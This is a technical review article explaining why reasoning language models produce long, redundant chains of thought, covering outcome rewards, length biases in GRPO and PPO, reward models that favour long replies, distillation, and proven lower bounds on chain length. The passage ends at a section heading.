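# Long and redundant reasoning in language models: causes, costs and control

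## What reasoning models write before they answer

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long stretch of working before it gives an answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought, and they call the working from a single run on one question a reasoning trace. OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) made the approach widely known, and by late 2026 the leading commercial models reason this way by default. The working raises scores in mathematics, programming and other tasks with many dependent steps. But on competition mathematics, a small open model can write eight or nine thousand tokens (word pieces) to reach an answer that is a single number.

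### Tokens, and why intermediate text helps

Language models read and write tokens: words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed list. They produce text one token at a time. Given a question $x$ and the tokens so far, $s_{<t}$, the network computes a probability for every token on its list. The software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole response is the product of these steps:

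$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(s_t \mid s_{<t}, x)$$

What matters here is the $s_{<t}$. Each new token can draw on all the earlier ones, and those include the model's own.

A language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so if it has to answer at once, it must fit the whole calculation into very few passes through the network. Written steps get around this limit because the result of one pass becomes input to the next. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reasoning models use about as many of their layers as the models they started from, which suggests that they improve by writing more text rather than by computing more deeply on each token.

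A small example comes from Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers. The question is the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and the reasoning (in summarised form) runs:

1071 = 2 × 462 + 147
462 = 3 × 147 + 21
147 = 7 × 21 + 0

Each line contains one division, which uses the remainder from the line above. The last nonzero remainder, 21, is the answer. To give 21 as the first token, a model would have to do all three divisions without writing anything down.

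Zeng, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, put the same idea as a formula. Write $y$ for the answer and $z$ for the chain of thought. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

When a model answers a hard question directly, it spreads its probability over many candidate answers. After it writes a sound $z$, most of the probability moves to one of them. In the example, 21 is almost the only plausible answer after the third line above. The formula also covers failures, because a mistaken $z$ can concentrate the probability just as strongly on a wrong answer.

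Raw traces are much less tidy than the three lines above. Zeng and colleagues print one from Qwen3-4B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model has four billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The problem is to find 7/30 @ 10/21, where the operation @ is defined on fractions by m/n @ p/q = m × p × (q/n). The calculation, 7 × 10 × 21/30 = 49, fits on one line. The trace first repeats the definition several times, along with the question of whether both fractions must be in lowest terms. It then reaches 49, repeats the calculation as a single fraction, and returns to the wording of the problem. The word "Wait" occurs 17 times, and the final answer is correct.

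Hu and colleagues cite Marjanović and colleagues (2025), who found a recurring cycle in reasoning traces: the model states the problem, breaks it into parts, reconsiders one or more times, and makes a final decision.

### From a prompt to a trained habit

The chain of thought began as a way of prompting ordinary models, which Zeng and colleagues credit to two papers from 2022. Jason Wei and colleagues put a few worked solutions into the prompt, and large models imitated the format and solved more problems. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect by adding one sentence, "Let's think step by step." Neither method changed the model. Zeng and colleagues still put that sentence in their test prompts for models that would reason without it.

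In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to write a chain of thought without being prompted to. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 and published its weights and a description of the method, which let outside researchers read complete traces and build similar models. Two training approaches have been widely used since then.

The first is reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. The model writes several attempts at each training problem; Zeng and colleagues use 16. A program checks each final answer against the known one, or runs the code if the task is programming, and gives, say, 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one. The training algorithm then compares each attempt's reward with the group average. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so the right attempts score 0.75 above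 it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the comparison provides no training signal. The program doesn't grade individual steps, so a detour in a successful trace gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem.

The second route is distillation, in which a weaker model (the student) learns to imitate a stronger one (the teacher). The teacher writes reasoning traces, and the student trains to predict each next token in them. The student picks up the teacher's style as well as its methods, including its long traces. DeepSeek used R1 as the teacher for a family of small models. Zeng and colleagues tested one with 1.5 billion parameters on four sets of mathematics problems, where it averaged 54.7% accuracy and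 8,589 tokens per response.

Developers usually combine imitation of example reasoning traces with reinforcement learning. According to Hu and colleagues, DeepSeek found that reinforcement learning alone was slow and produced badly structured text that mixed languages. Training on example traces first fixed these problems, and this order became standard. However, imitation can lower performance on problems unlike the training examples, and later reinforcement learning recovers only part of the loss.

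Researchers disagree about how much new skill reinforcement learning adds. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment by Yue and colleagues (2025) that gave models many attempts at each problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. With enough attempts, models did as well without reinforcement learning as with it. This suggests that the training mostly makes models more likely to succeed on the first try at problems they could already solve. Other groups, however, have found that trained models produce solutions the original model never did. To reconcile these findings, Hu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities when earlier training has supplied the component skills. That seems plausible, but the evidence comes from controlled synthetic tasks and doesn't settle the question for the largest commercial models.

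In commercial products, reasoning used to be optional and is now the default. Anthropic left thinking off unless a developer turned it on in most of its models up to Claude Opus 4.8. From the Claude 5 generation, thinking is on by default, and it cannot be turned off in the strongest models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, the model now determines for each request when to think and how much. In the company's tests, a line in the prompt asking for a direct answer usually stopped the previous version from thinking, but it stopped Claude Fable 5.2 only at the lowest setting of a coarse control called effort.

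OpenAI and Google have moved in the same direction. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists no setting that turns reasoning off for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, though the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna have one. Google's Gemini 3 models adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the request, and users can't turn it off in Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for the earlier GPT-5.5, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem.

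### Which text users see

Anyone who runs an open model such as Qwen3 or DeepSeek-R1 can read the full trace. It is part of the output, and a pair of markers separates it from the answer.

The large American companies show less of the reasoning. Anthropic never returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes, but on recent models the default is an empty field. The response also includes the full reasoning in encrypted form, which a program can send back on the next turn but cannot read. Anthropic says it summarises the reasoning to prevent misuse, and a user who tries to get the reasoning into the answer itself may receive a refusal. OpenAI also hides the raw text and supplies a summary only on request, together with a count of the reasoning tokens. Google offers summaries on request as well. All three charge for the full hidden text.

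A summary can still be longer than the answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model is asked for the capital of France. The summary is about seventy words long and is partly about keeping the reply brief, while the answer is six words long.

For research, the consequence is a lopsided body of evidence. Outsiders can cut, edit and count the complete traces of open models, most of them small. With the strongest models they have a summary at best, a token count and the answer. (Whether even a complete trace reflects how the model reached its answer is a separate question.)

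### What the extra text buys

Studies of reasoning length rely on a handful of tests, and five of them come up repeatedly:

- GSM8K is a set of grade-school word problems that take a few steps of arithmetic each.
- MATH-500 has 500 problems from a larger collection of high-school competition mathematics.
- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, an annual contest for strong high-school students with 30 problems a year. Every answer is a whole number. One problem from 2025 asks for the sum of all bases b > 9 in which 17 divides 97 (the answer is 70).
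- GPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, written to be hard even for someone with a search engine. Testers often use a subset of 198.
- LiveCodeBench collects programming-contest problems along with their publication dates, so that testers can pick ones newer than a model's training data.

The easier tests no longer separate strong models. Zeng and colleagues ran six larger models with practically no limit on length, and all scored between 98.0% and 99.2% on MATH-500.

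Small models still show clear differences, and an open model lets researchers isolate what the reasoning contributes. Zeng and colleagues ran the same Qwen3-4B weights with thinking on and off, changing nothing else. They tested on AIME and MATH-500, as well as AMC, an easier American contest, and OlympiadBench, a collection of olympiad-level problems.

| Test | Problems | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Gain (points) |
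|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 40.0 |
| AMC | 83 | 84.3% | 57.8% | 26.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 68.4% | 49.0% | 19.4 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 95.8% | 85.0% | 10.8 |
| Mean of the four tests | | 77.1% | 53.0% | 24.1 |
| Average tokens per response | | 8,728 | 1,943 | |

With 4.5 times as many tokens, the model's accuracy rose by 24 percentage points. It gained the fewest points on MATH-500, where it could gain at most 15. Reasoning removed nearly three quarters of its errors on MATH-500 and half on AIME.

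The headline figure is a plain mean over the four tests, so the 30 AIME problems together count as much as the 675 from OlympiadBench. Counting every problem equally gives 79.9% against 62.9%, a gain of 17 points. AIME is also a coarse measure, since one problem is worth 3.3 points. In the same experiments, the larger Qwen3-8B scored 46.7% on AIME, solving four fewer problems than the 4B model.

With "reasoning off", the model still writes out some working. Its average of 1,943 tokens is far more than a bare answer needs, so the comparison is between a long trace and a shorter worked solution. How well a model does with the shorter kind depends on its training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a separately trained version with no thinking mode, reached 71.8% with 3,573 tokens. Compared with that model, the long trace adds about 5 points and uses more than twice as much text.

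The benefit of reasoning also depends on whether the token limit is high enough for the trace to finish. When Zeng and colleagues limited Qwen3-4B to 8,192 tokens per response, its mean score with reasoning on was 62.4%, and its AIME score fell from 60% to 30%.

Outsiders can't repeat the on/off experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra, because neither model has the switch. Token counts allow a looser comparison between other large models. In the runs without a practical limit, Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 91.4% on the four tests with 4,844 tokens per response, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus averaged 92.2% with 18,099. Qwen wrote almost four times as much as Gemini for nearly the same accuracy. Because both models were given the same problems, difficulty can't explain the difference, which leaves the models and how their developers trained them.

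## Why training makes the reasoning long

Reasoning grows longer during training, though developers seldom ask for this directly. Researchers have traced the growth to several sources: a reward that doesn't penalize length, details of the training algorithms, reward models that score long answers higher, and tendencies that models had before reinforcement learning. Several of these can operate in the same training run, which makes it hard to say how much of the length reflects better reasoning.

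### A reward that does not count tokens

Under an outcome reward, a correct answer earns 1 whether it follows 500 tokens of reasoning or 50,000. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, built a small mathematical model of the consequences. In this model a problem needs $K$ successful advances, and at each step the language model takes one of three actions:

- Advance: it attempts real progress, which succeeds with probability $p$, independently of earlier attempts.
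- Idle: it writes text that makes no progress, such as a restatement or another check.
- Stop: it ends the trace and gives its answer.

Write $T$ for the step at which it stops and $n_A$ for the number of successes by then. The reward $R$ is 1 if $n_A \geq K$ and 0 otherwise, and training maximises

$$J_\lambda = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[T]$$

where $\lambda$ is the price of a step. An outcome reward has $\lambda = 0$, so only the probability of success counts. Zhai and colleagues state a theorem for this case: no policy with a finite expected length is optimal. (A policy is a rule for choosing the next action from the trace so far.) They conclude that overthinking follows from the reward whatever the algorithm, the data or the starting model, and that any remedy has to put a price on length.

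The theorem is false as stated. A counterexample is the policy that advances until it has $K$ successes and then stops. Each attempt has a fixed chance $p$ of success, so the policy eventually reaches $K$ successes with certainty. No policy can do better than that, so this one is optimal. Its expected length is finite, because each success takes $1/p$ attempts on average and the whole trace therefore takes $K/p$, which is six attempts when $K = 3$ and $p = 0.5$.

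The error is in the step meant to show that every policy of finite expected length sometimes fails. That step treats the number of attempts as independent of their results, so that the number of successes follows a binomial distribution. But the policy above uses the results to decide when to stop. If it stopped after six attempts, exactly three of them succeeded, whereas the binomial formula gives a 34% chance of fewer than three. Another part of the proof contains a counterexample, in which Zhai and colleagues take a policy that sometimes stops too early and make it continue until it has $K$ successes. The new policy always succeeds, and its expected length is still finite because the change adds at most $K/p$ attempts on average.

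The weaker claim that the reward does not discourage surplus text still holds. A policy that idles for a thousand steps after its third success earns a reward of 1, the same as a policy that stops immediately after that success.

The reward also favours continuing when the model can't tell whether it has succeeded. Suppose the model must fix the number of attempts in advance and needs at least $K = 3$ successes, each attempt succeeding with probability $p = 0.5$. It reaches three successes 65.6% of the time with six attempts, 94.5% with ten and 99.98% with twenty. Each further attempt raises the probability, though by less and less. For policies that fix the number of attempts in advance, the binomial step is therefore correct, as is the claim that no finite length is optimal.

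Real language models are somewhere in between. They can read their own working but not the grader's result, so some of the "idle" text is useful because a second calculation can show whether the first was right when the model is uncertain. The mathematical model also leaves out the possibility that further work spoils a correct solution, which sometimes happens in real traces.

In practice, training always has a token limit, and a trace that runs into it usually scores zero. This crudely penalizes length but has little effect on traces that already fit. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) continued the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of 8,192 tokens. The average length of its traces on four sets of mathematics problems fell only from 6,057 tokens to 5,719, or to 5,597 with a limit of 4,096.

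The outcome reward does little to determine how long the reasoning is, because all correct traces receive the same reward, regardless of length. Other parts of the training process determine whether short or long traces become more common.

### Dividing by response length

One of those parts is the algorithm that turns rewards into changes to the weights. DeepSeek trained R1 with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and much of the open research since then has used it too. It makes the group comparison from the previous section, but also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For $G$ attempts with rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

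$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}$$

In the earlier example, where 4 of 16 attempts are right, the standard deviation is 0.433, so the right attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones have an advantage of −0.58. If 8 of the 16 are right, the advantages are 1 and −1. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage.

GRPO then maximises the following, apart from an optional term that keeps the model close to its starting point:

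$$J = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C_1}{|o_1|} + \dots + \frac{C_G}{|o_G|}\right)$$

where $C_i$ adds up one term for each token $t$ of attempt $i$:

$$C_i = \sum_t \min\!\left(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\right)$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in attempt $i$, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ of that attempt under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The ratio starts at 1, and training raises it when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The clip removes the incentive to move it much more than $\varepsilon$ from 1 in a single round.

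Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the factor $1/|o_i|$, which averages over an answer's tokens, biases training towards short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.001 in an answer of 1,000 tokens but only −0.0001 in one of 10,000, so the update discourages the longer answer's tokens a tenth as strongly. For correct answers the weights are positive, so the update encourages the shorter answer's tokens more strongly.

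The division has no basis in the quantity that training is supposed to maximise. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum, and the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A} \sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \nabla \log \pi(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

where $\pi$ is the model's probability for a token, given the question $q$ and the earlier tokens. Nothing here divides by $|o|$. The division by the standard deviation doesn't belong either: it gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

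Liu and colleagues found the same length division in five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't include it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every text block has the same length, so dividing by length changes nothing.

Their correction, called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. They tested it by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition problems with a reward of 1 or 0. Under both algorithms, responses at first grew longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept growing after the reward began to level off, whereas under Dr. GRPO the growth slowed. On five mathematics tests, the Dr. GRPO model's wrong answers were much shorter than the GRPO model's, and its accuracy was about the same. A repeat with a three-billion-parameter Llama model gave a similar result. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions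 at once, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object to the argument. A longer answer has more tokens as well as a smaller weight on each, so the total weight of a response doesn't depend on its length. This is true, but the correct gradient would give the 10,000-token answer ten times the total weight of the 1,000-token one, and by that standard GRPO still underweights it. Fatemi and colleagues arrive at the same direction by another route. Every finished response ends with a token that stops the text. When the advantage is negative, the update makes that token less likely at that point, so the model tends to continue. (The update also makes the preceding tokens less likely, so this is a tendency and not a proof about length.)

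If either argument is right, the growth should come from training on wrong answers. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues tested this in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in three ways: with GRPO, with a simpler method that raised the probability of correct answers and lowered that of wrong ones, and with that simpler method on correct answers only. In the first two runs, wrong answers became shorter at first and then much longer, while correct ones grew only slightly. In the third run, neither kind grew much.

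Training on wrong answers as well as correct ones lengthened this model's responses, but it also improved accuracy. The model solved 53.6% of the test puzzles when trained on correct answers alone, compared with 65.9% when the simpler method used both correct and wrong answers and 71.4% with GRPO.

Correct answers should push training towards shorter reasoning, but they have no effect when every attempt at a problem is right. Training therefore doesn't encourage brevity on the easiest problems, where a short trace would most obviously be enough. Mu and colleagues made eight attempts at each problem in two widely used training sets and got a mix of right and wrong answers on only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other.

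### Where PPO assigns the blame

PPO, or proximal policy optimization, is the algorithm from which GRPO derives. It doesn't compare attempts within a group. It trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from the text so far. Write $V(s_t)$ for that prediction at token $t$, and $r_t$ for the reward, which is zero until the last token. The change in the prediction from one token to the next is

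$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and the advantage of a token is a weighted sum of this change and the later ones:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \geq 0} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the per-step penalty above. It lies between 0 and 1 and is commonly set to 0.95.

Suppose the prediction hardly changes until the end, when the outcome differs from it by $R$. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the last token gets an advantage of $R$ and the one before it $0.95R$. A token 100 places earlier gets only $0.006R$. The advantages of all the tokens add up to about $R/(1-\lambda)$, or $20R$, however long the response is. Fatemi and colleagues then average over its $T$ tokens and obtain a loss, the quantity that training reduces, of about

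$$L \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

For a wrong answer with $R = -0.5$, the loss falls from 0.01 at 1,000 tokens to 0.001 at 10,000. For a correct answer, $R$ is positive, and the loss is lowest when the response is short.

With $\lambda = 1$, every token gets an advantage of about $R$, so the average is also about $R$ and the main term no longer depends on $T$. But the value network's errors now accumulate instead of fading, and the bound on their effect grows in proportion to $T$. Fatemi and colleagues report that this makes training slow and unstable, and that it may favour short responses whether or not they are correct. They recommend setting $\lambda$ below 1.

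The $T$ in the loss comes from averaging over the response's tokens, which Liu and colleagues consider a programming mistake. If the implementation summed over the tokens instead, the loss for $\lambda$ below 1 would be the same at every length. A lower loss for longer responses also doesn't necessarily make the model write longer ones, because training follows the gradient and can't set $T$ directly. The advantages provide a more direct mechanism. With $\lambda$ at 0.95, nearly all the penalty for a wrong answer falls on its last few dozen tokens, including the one that ended it, so the update mainly makes the model less likely to finish that way.

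In the experiment that accompanies this analysis, Fatemi and colleagues used PPO to train DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it had never solved in extensive sampling. Every attempt received a reward of −0.5, and the responses grew longer as the loss fell. Since no attempt was right, training had no successful reasoning to reinforce, so the growth can't have been a learned skill.

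With GRPO, responses on four such problems instead fell to fewer than 80 tokens. Every attempt was wrong, so all the advantages were zero, which left only the term that holds the model close to its starting point. Whether failure on hard problems lengthens reasoning therefore depends on how the algorithm handles the failures.

PPO can also shorten reasoning. When Fatemi and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on eight competition problems that it could sometimes solve, its average response length fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965 on MATH-500 and from 12,104 to 6,752 on AIME 2024. Accuracy fell by 3.2 and 2.5 points respectively, so their description of accuracy as maintained is slightly overstated, although it rose by 12.5 points on a set of multiple-choice science questions. The reward in this experiment did not penalize length, so the claim by Zhai and colleagues that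 a remedy must include a length penalty is too strong.

### A related method that shortens responses

Dividing by length does not always make reasoning longer. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that handles both images and text, with two algorithms that divide by length, keeping all other settings the same. (This is a different Liu from the lead author of the Dr. GRPO paper.) The model's responses grew longer under GRPO but steadily shorter under Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO).

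Zheng and colleagues introduced GSPO in 2025 to stabilise the training of models that use only part of their network for each token. It replaces the separate probability ratios for tokens with one ratio for the whole response $y_i$:

$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

The exponent brings the division by length back in, so GSPO has the same bias as GRPO. But when $s_i$ passes the clipping limit, GSPO drops the entire response from the update, whereas GRPO drops single tokens. Developers also tend to set the upper limit further from 1 than the lower one; Liu, Yin and colleagues used 0.0025 above and 0.002 below. GSPO drops a wrong response when its ratio falls below the lower limit, and a correct one when its ratio rises above the upper limit. Because the lower limit is closer to 1, it drops more wrong responses than correct ones.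 Correct answers therefore dominate the update, and among them the bias favours the short ones.

To remove the bias, Liu, Yin and colleagues introduced LUSPO, which multiplies each response's term by the response's length and so cancels the $1/|y_i|$ in the gradient. With Qwen2.5-7B, responses averaged 3,940 tokens under LUSPO and 2,611 under GSPO. With a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the averages were 11,014 and 6,757. The larger model was also more accurate on AIME 2025 under LUSPO, scoring 76.3% compared with 59.2% under GSPO.

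Correcting for length made responses shorter in the Dr. GRPO experiment and longer in this one. The two results are compatible because the bias can shorten or lengthen responses, depending on whether correct or wrong answers have more influence on the update. The training problems matter for the same reason. GSPO shortened the vision model's responses when the training set consisted of general science and diagram questions, but lengthened them when the set also included harder mathematics.

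Liu, Yin and colleagues also argue that the bias has a "not very significant" effect in GRPO itself, because correct and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update. Before clipping, the contributions are exactly equal. For example, with 4 correct answers out of 16, 4 × 1.73 and 12 × 0.58 both come to about 6.9. But equal totals don't make the effects on length cancel out, because the bias favours short answers among the correct ones and long answers among the wrong ones. Neither they nor Liu and colleagues, in the Dr. GRPO paper, report an experiment that changes only the length division in GRPO, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

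### Reward models that prefer long answers

Many requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer that a program could check. For these, developers train a reward model on pairs of replies in which a person or another language model has marked the better one, and they use the reward model's score in place of the 1 or 0. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, lengthens text in a simpler way. If the reward model gives higher scores to longer replies, the language model learns to write them.

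Training made replies longer even before reasoning models existed. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on three kinds of questions. On general questions that call for about a paragraph, the average reply grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared rewards before and after training among replies of similar length, only 2% of the improvement remained. For technical questions, 53% remained, so length explained only about half of the improvement there.

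In another test, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. On the general questions, language models acting as judges preferred the trained model's replies to the untrained model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when training used the real reward model. The judges may also favor length, but the similar results suggest that the model learned little from the reward model except to write longer replies.

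Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) found the problem again with newer models in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*. They trained Qwen3-8B on chat requests with GRPO and a recent reward model. Its average reply on the Arena-Hard test grew from 1,171 tokens to 2,343, while its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. The smaller Qwen3-4B provides clearer evidence that extra text can be useless. Its replies on AlpacaEval, another chat test, grew from 737 tokens to 1,993, while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

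Their remedy, GR³, rescales the reward according to the length of a reply, $\ell_i$, relative to the average in its group, $\bar{\ell}$:

$$\hat{R}_i = R_i \cdot \frac{1}{1 + \alpha\,\ell_i/\bar{\ell}}$$

Li and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.33$, so a reply of average length keeps 75% of its reward, one twice as long keeps 60%, and one half as long keeps 86%. Because the formula multiplies the reward, a worthless reply gets no reward however short it is. When they subtracted a length penalty instead, the model quickly learned to write very short, lower-quality text. A large $\alpha$ can also make a good reply of normal length look worse than average, so they chose the largest value that almost never does this.

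With rescaled rewards, Qwen3-8B scored 92.8 and its replies averaged 1,178 tokens. Training improved the score slightly more than it had without rescaling, with almost no increase in length.

These are chat replies with thinking mode switched off, so the doubling doesn't measure longer reasoning. A reward model that scores only the visible answer would not directly reward or penalize the text before it. The result is relevant to reasoning when developers score the whole response with a learned reward.

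### Habits from earlier training

All these mechanisms depend on existing behavior, because reinforcement learning can only make text more common if the model already produces it occasionally. Models do backtrack and recheck their work before any reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek had reported that these habits emerged during the training of R1-Zero, a version of R1 that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave 500 competition problems to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model from which R1-Zero started. Even before any reinforcement learning, its responses contained a fair number of self-corrections, such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they examined wrote such passages too.

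The same analysis found that reinforcement learning had made self-reflection more common in R1-Zero, but the responses that contained it weren't necessarily more accurate. This is some evidence that "Wait" doesn't always signal better reasoning, although a model may also reconsider more on hard problems, where its accuracy is lower anyway.

Distillation passes on long reasoning more directly, since the student learns to imitate the teacher's detours and to stop where the teacher stopped. DeepSeek trained its original distilled models by imitation alone, so their long traces can't come from reinforcement learning applied to the students themselves. Zhai and colleagues extend their theorem to these models and claim that a student inherits an unbounded expected length, which doesn't follow because the teacher's traces were finite. The weaker claim that a student learns to produce surplus text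 from its teacher is much more plausible.

A student model's traces can still be shorter or longer than its teacher's. Zhai and colleagues counted the steps in correct traces. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12 steps and its seven-billion-parameter student averaged 5.5. On the harder MATH-500, the teacher averaged 21 and the student 32. A weaker model may need more attempts on harder problems, which would add length beyond what it learned from the teacher.

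### Learned skill and by-product

Longer text after training can mean that the model has learned to do more useful work, or that it writes more for the same result. Comparing the change in length with the change in accuracy is a rough way to tell which. Of the four cases in the table, the first three compare a model before and after further training, and the last compares two algorithms.

| Training | Test | Tokens | Accuracy |
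|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on a distilled 7B model (Li and colleagues) | MATH-500 | 3,994 → 5,006 | 92.1% → 92.1% |
| GRPO on the same model (Li and colleagues) | AIME 2024 | 13,213 → 11,079 | 52.4% → 57.1% |
| PPO on eight problems, distilled 7B model (Fatemi and colleagues) | MATH-500 | 3,718 → 2,041 | 92.9% → 90.3% |
| LUSPO in place of GSPO, 30B model (Liu, Yin and colleagues) | AIME 2024 | 6,757 → 11,014 | 76.7% → 83.6% |

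The extra text in the first row looks like a by-product, since it grew by a quarter with no gain. When Li and colleagues trained the same model with rescaled rewards, it reached 94.0% on MATH-500 with 1,764 tokens, so most of the 5,006 tokens were unnecessary. The GRPO formula they give doesn't divide by response length, which suggests that surplus text can grow without the bias this division introduces. In the second row, the same training run improved the model on harder problems while shortening its traces.

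The extra length in the last row is the most likely to be useful, because the model trained with LUSPO wrote 63% more and solved more problems. But LUSPO also changes how strongly each response influences training, so the extra text may not be the cause of the gain. The Dr. GRPO experiment also suggests that some growth is useful, because responses still got longer as the reward rose after Liu and colleagues removed the bias.

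Harder problems produce both longer attempts and more mistakes, whichever algorithm trained the model, so the length of wrong answers is limited evidence of how training affects length. Fatemi and colleagues found that the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 3,518 tokens on MATH-500 when it was right and 11,519 when it was wrong. They found the same pattern in Phi-4, a model that isn't trained for long reasoning, which averaged 529 tokens when right and 1,107 when wrong.

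In all these experiments, researchers trained open models with at most 30 billion parameters, so the balance between skill and by-product could differ in the largest commercial systems. The two are also not always separate. Fatemi and colleagues suggest that failures first push a model towards longer text, and that some of the longer attempts then happen to reach the right answer. The outcome reward then reinforces the whole trace, including whatever part of the extra text helped the model reach that answer.

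## How length grows with the depth of the problem

Some problems need a long chain of thought no matter how the model is trained. For a few simple tasks, researchers have proved how fast the chain must grow with the size of the input. For ordinary problems there are only experiments, which measure depth in very different ways.

### What a model has to write down

The simplest case is parity, the question of whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. One way to answer it is to note after each digit whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. For 1011 the notes are odd, odd, even, odd, so the answer is odd. This chain takes one step per digit. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a much shorter chain could also give the answer.

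They proved that it can't, for an idealised version of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer's layers contain attention heads, which gather information from earlier positions in the text. A real head takes a weighted average over many positions. The proof makes these assumptions:

- Each head reads only the one position that scores highest ("hard attention").
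- The number of layers and heads stays fixed as the input grows, although the vectors inside the network may become wider.
- The weights may differ from one input length to another.
- The chain must lead to the right answer on every string, and its length is that of the longest chain any string of that size requires.

Under these assumptions, a string of $n$ digits needs at least $cn$ steps, for some constant $c > 0$. The digit-by-digit chain has $n$ steps, so it is at most a constant factor longer than the shortest possible chain.

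Each head reads only one position, but which position it reads depends on the whole input. A single head can therefore check whether all the digits are ones by attending to a zero if there is one. This takes no chain, even though every digit can matter. So the fact that every digit matters for parity is not enough to show that parity needs a chain.

The proof shows that if the chain grew more slowly than the string, one could fix some of the digits so that the heads never take in enough of the others. The answer would then stay the same however one filled in the rest. This is easy for the all-ones question, since a single zero decides the answer, but impossible for parity, because flipping any one digit changes the answer.

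Amiri and colleagues prove similar bounds for multiplying two numbers, finding the median of a list, and deciding whether a path connects two points in a network. The length required for multiplication also depends on the method. The grade-school procedure takes about $n^2$ steps for two $n$-digit numbers, whereas one that uses the Fourier transform takes about $n \log n$, which is close to the lower bound.

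The bounds describe how the chain grows with the length of the string, so the chain can still be shortened at any given length. When Amiri and colleagues trained small transformers on strings of up to 500 digits and supplied only every $k$-th note, the models still succeeded with $k$ up to about 3. The chain can lose about two thirds of its steps, but what remains still grows with the string. If the model writes only dots in place of the notes, the number of dots has to grow faster than any fixed power of $n$, and in the experiments dots helped much less than real notes.

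Real attention is more flexible than hard attention. Other researchers have constructed transformers that compute parity without a chain of thought, but in practice models fail to learn to do this on long strings. Nobody has established whether more realistic attention would allow short chains that a model can learn. On both parity and multiplication, the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini wrote chains whose length grew at least in proportion to the length of the input.

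### A minimum for each question

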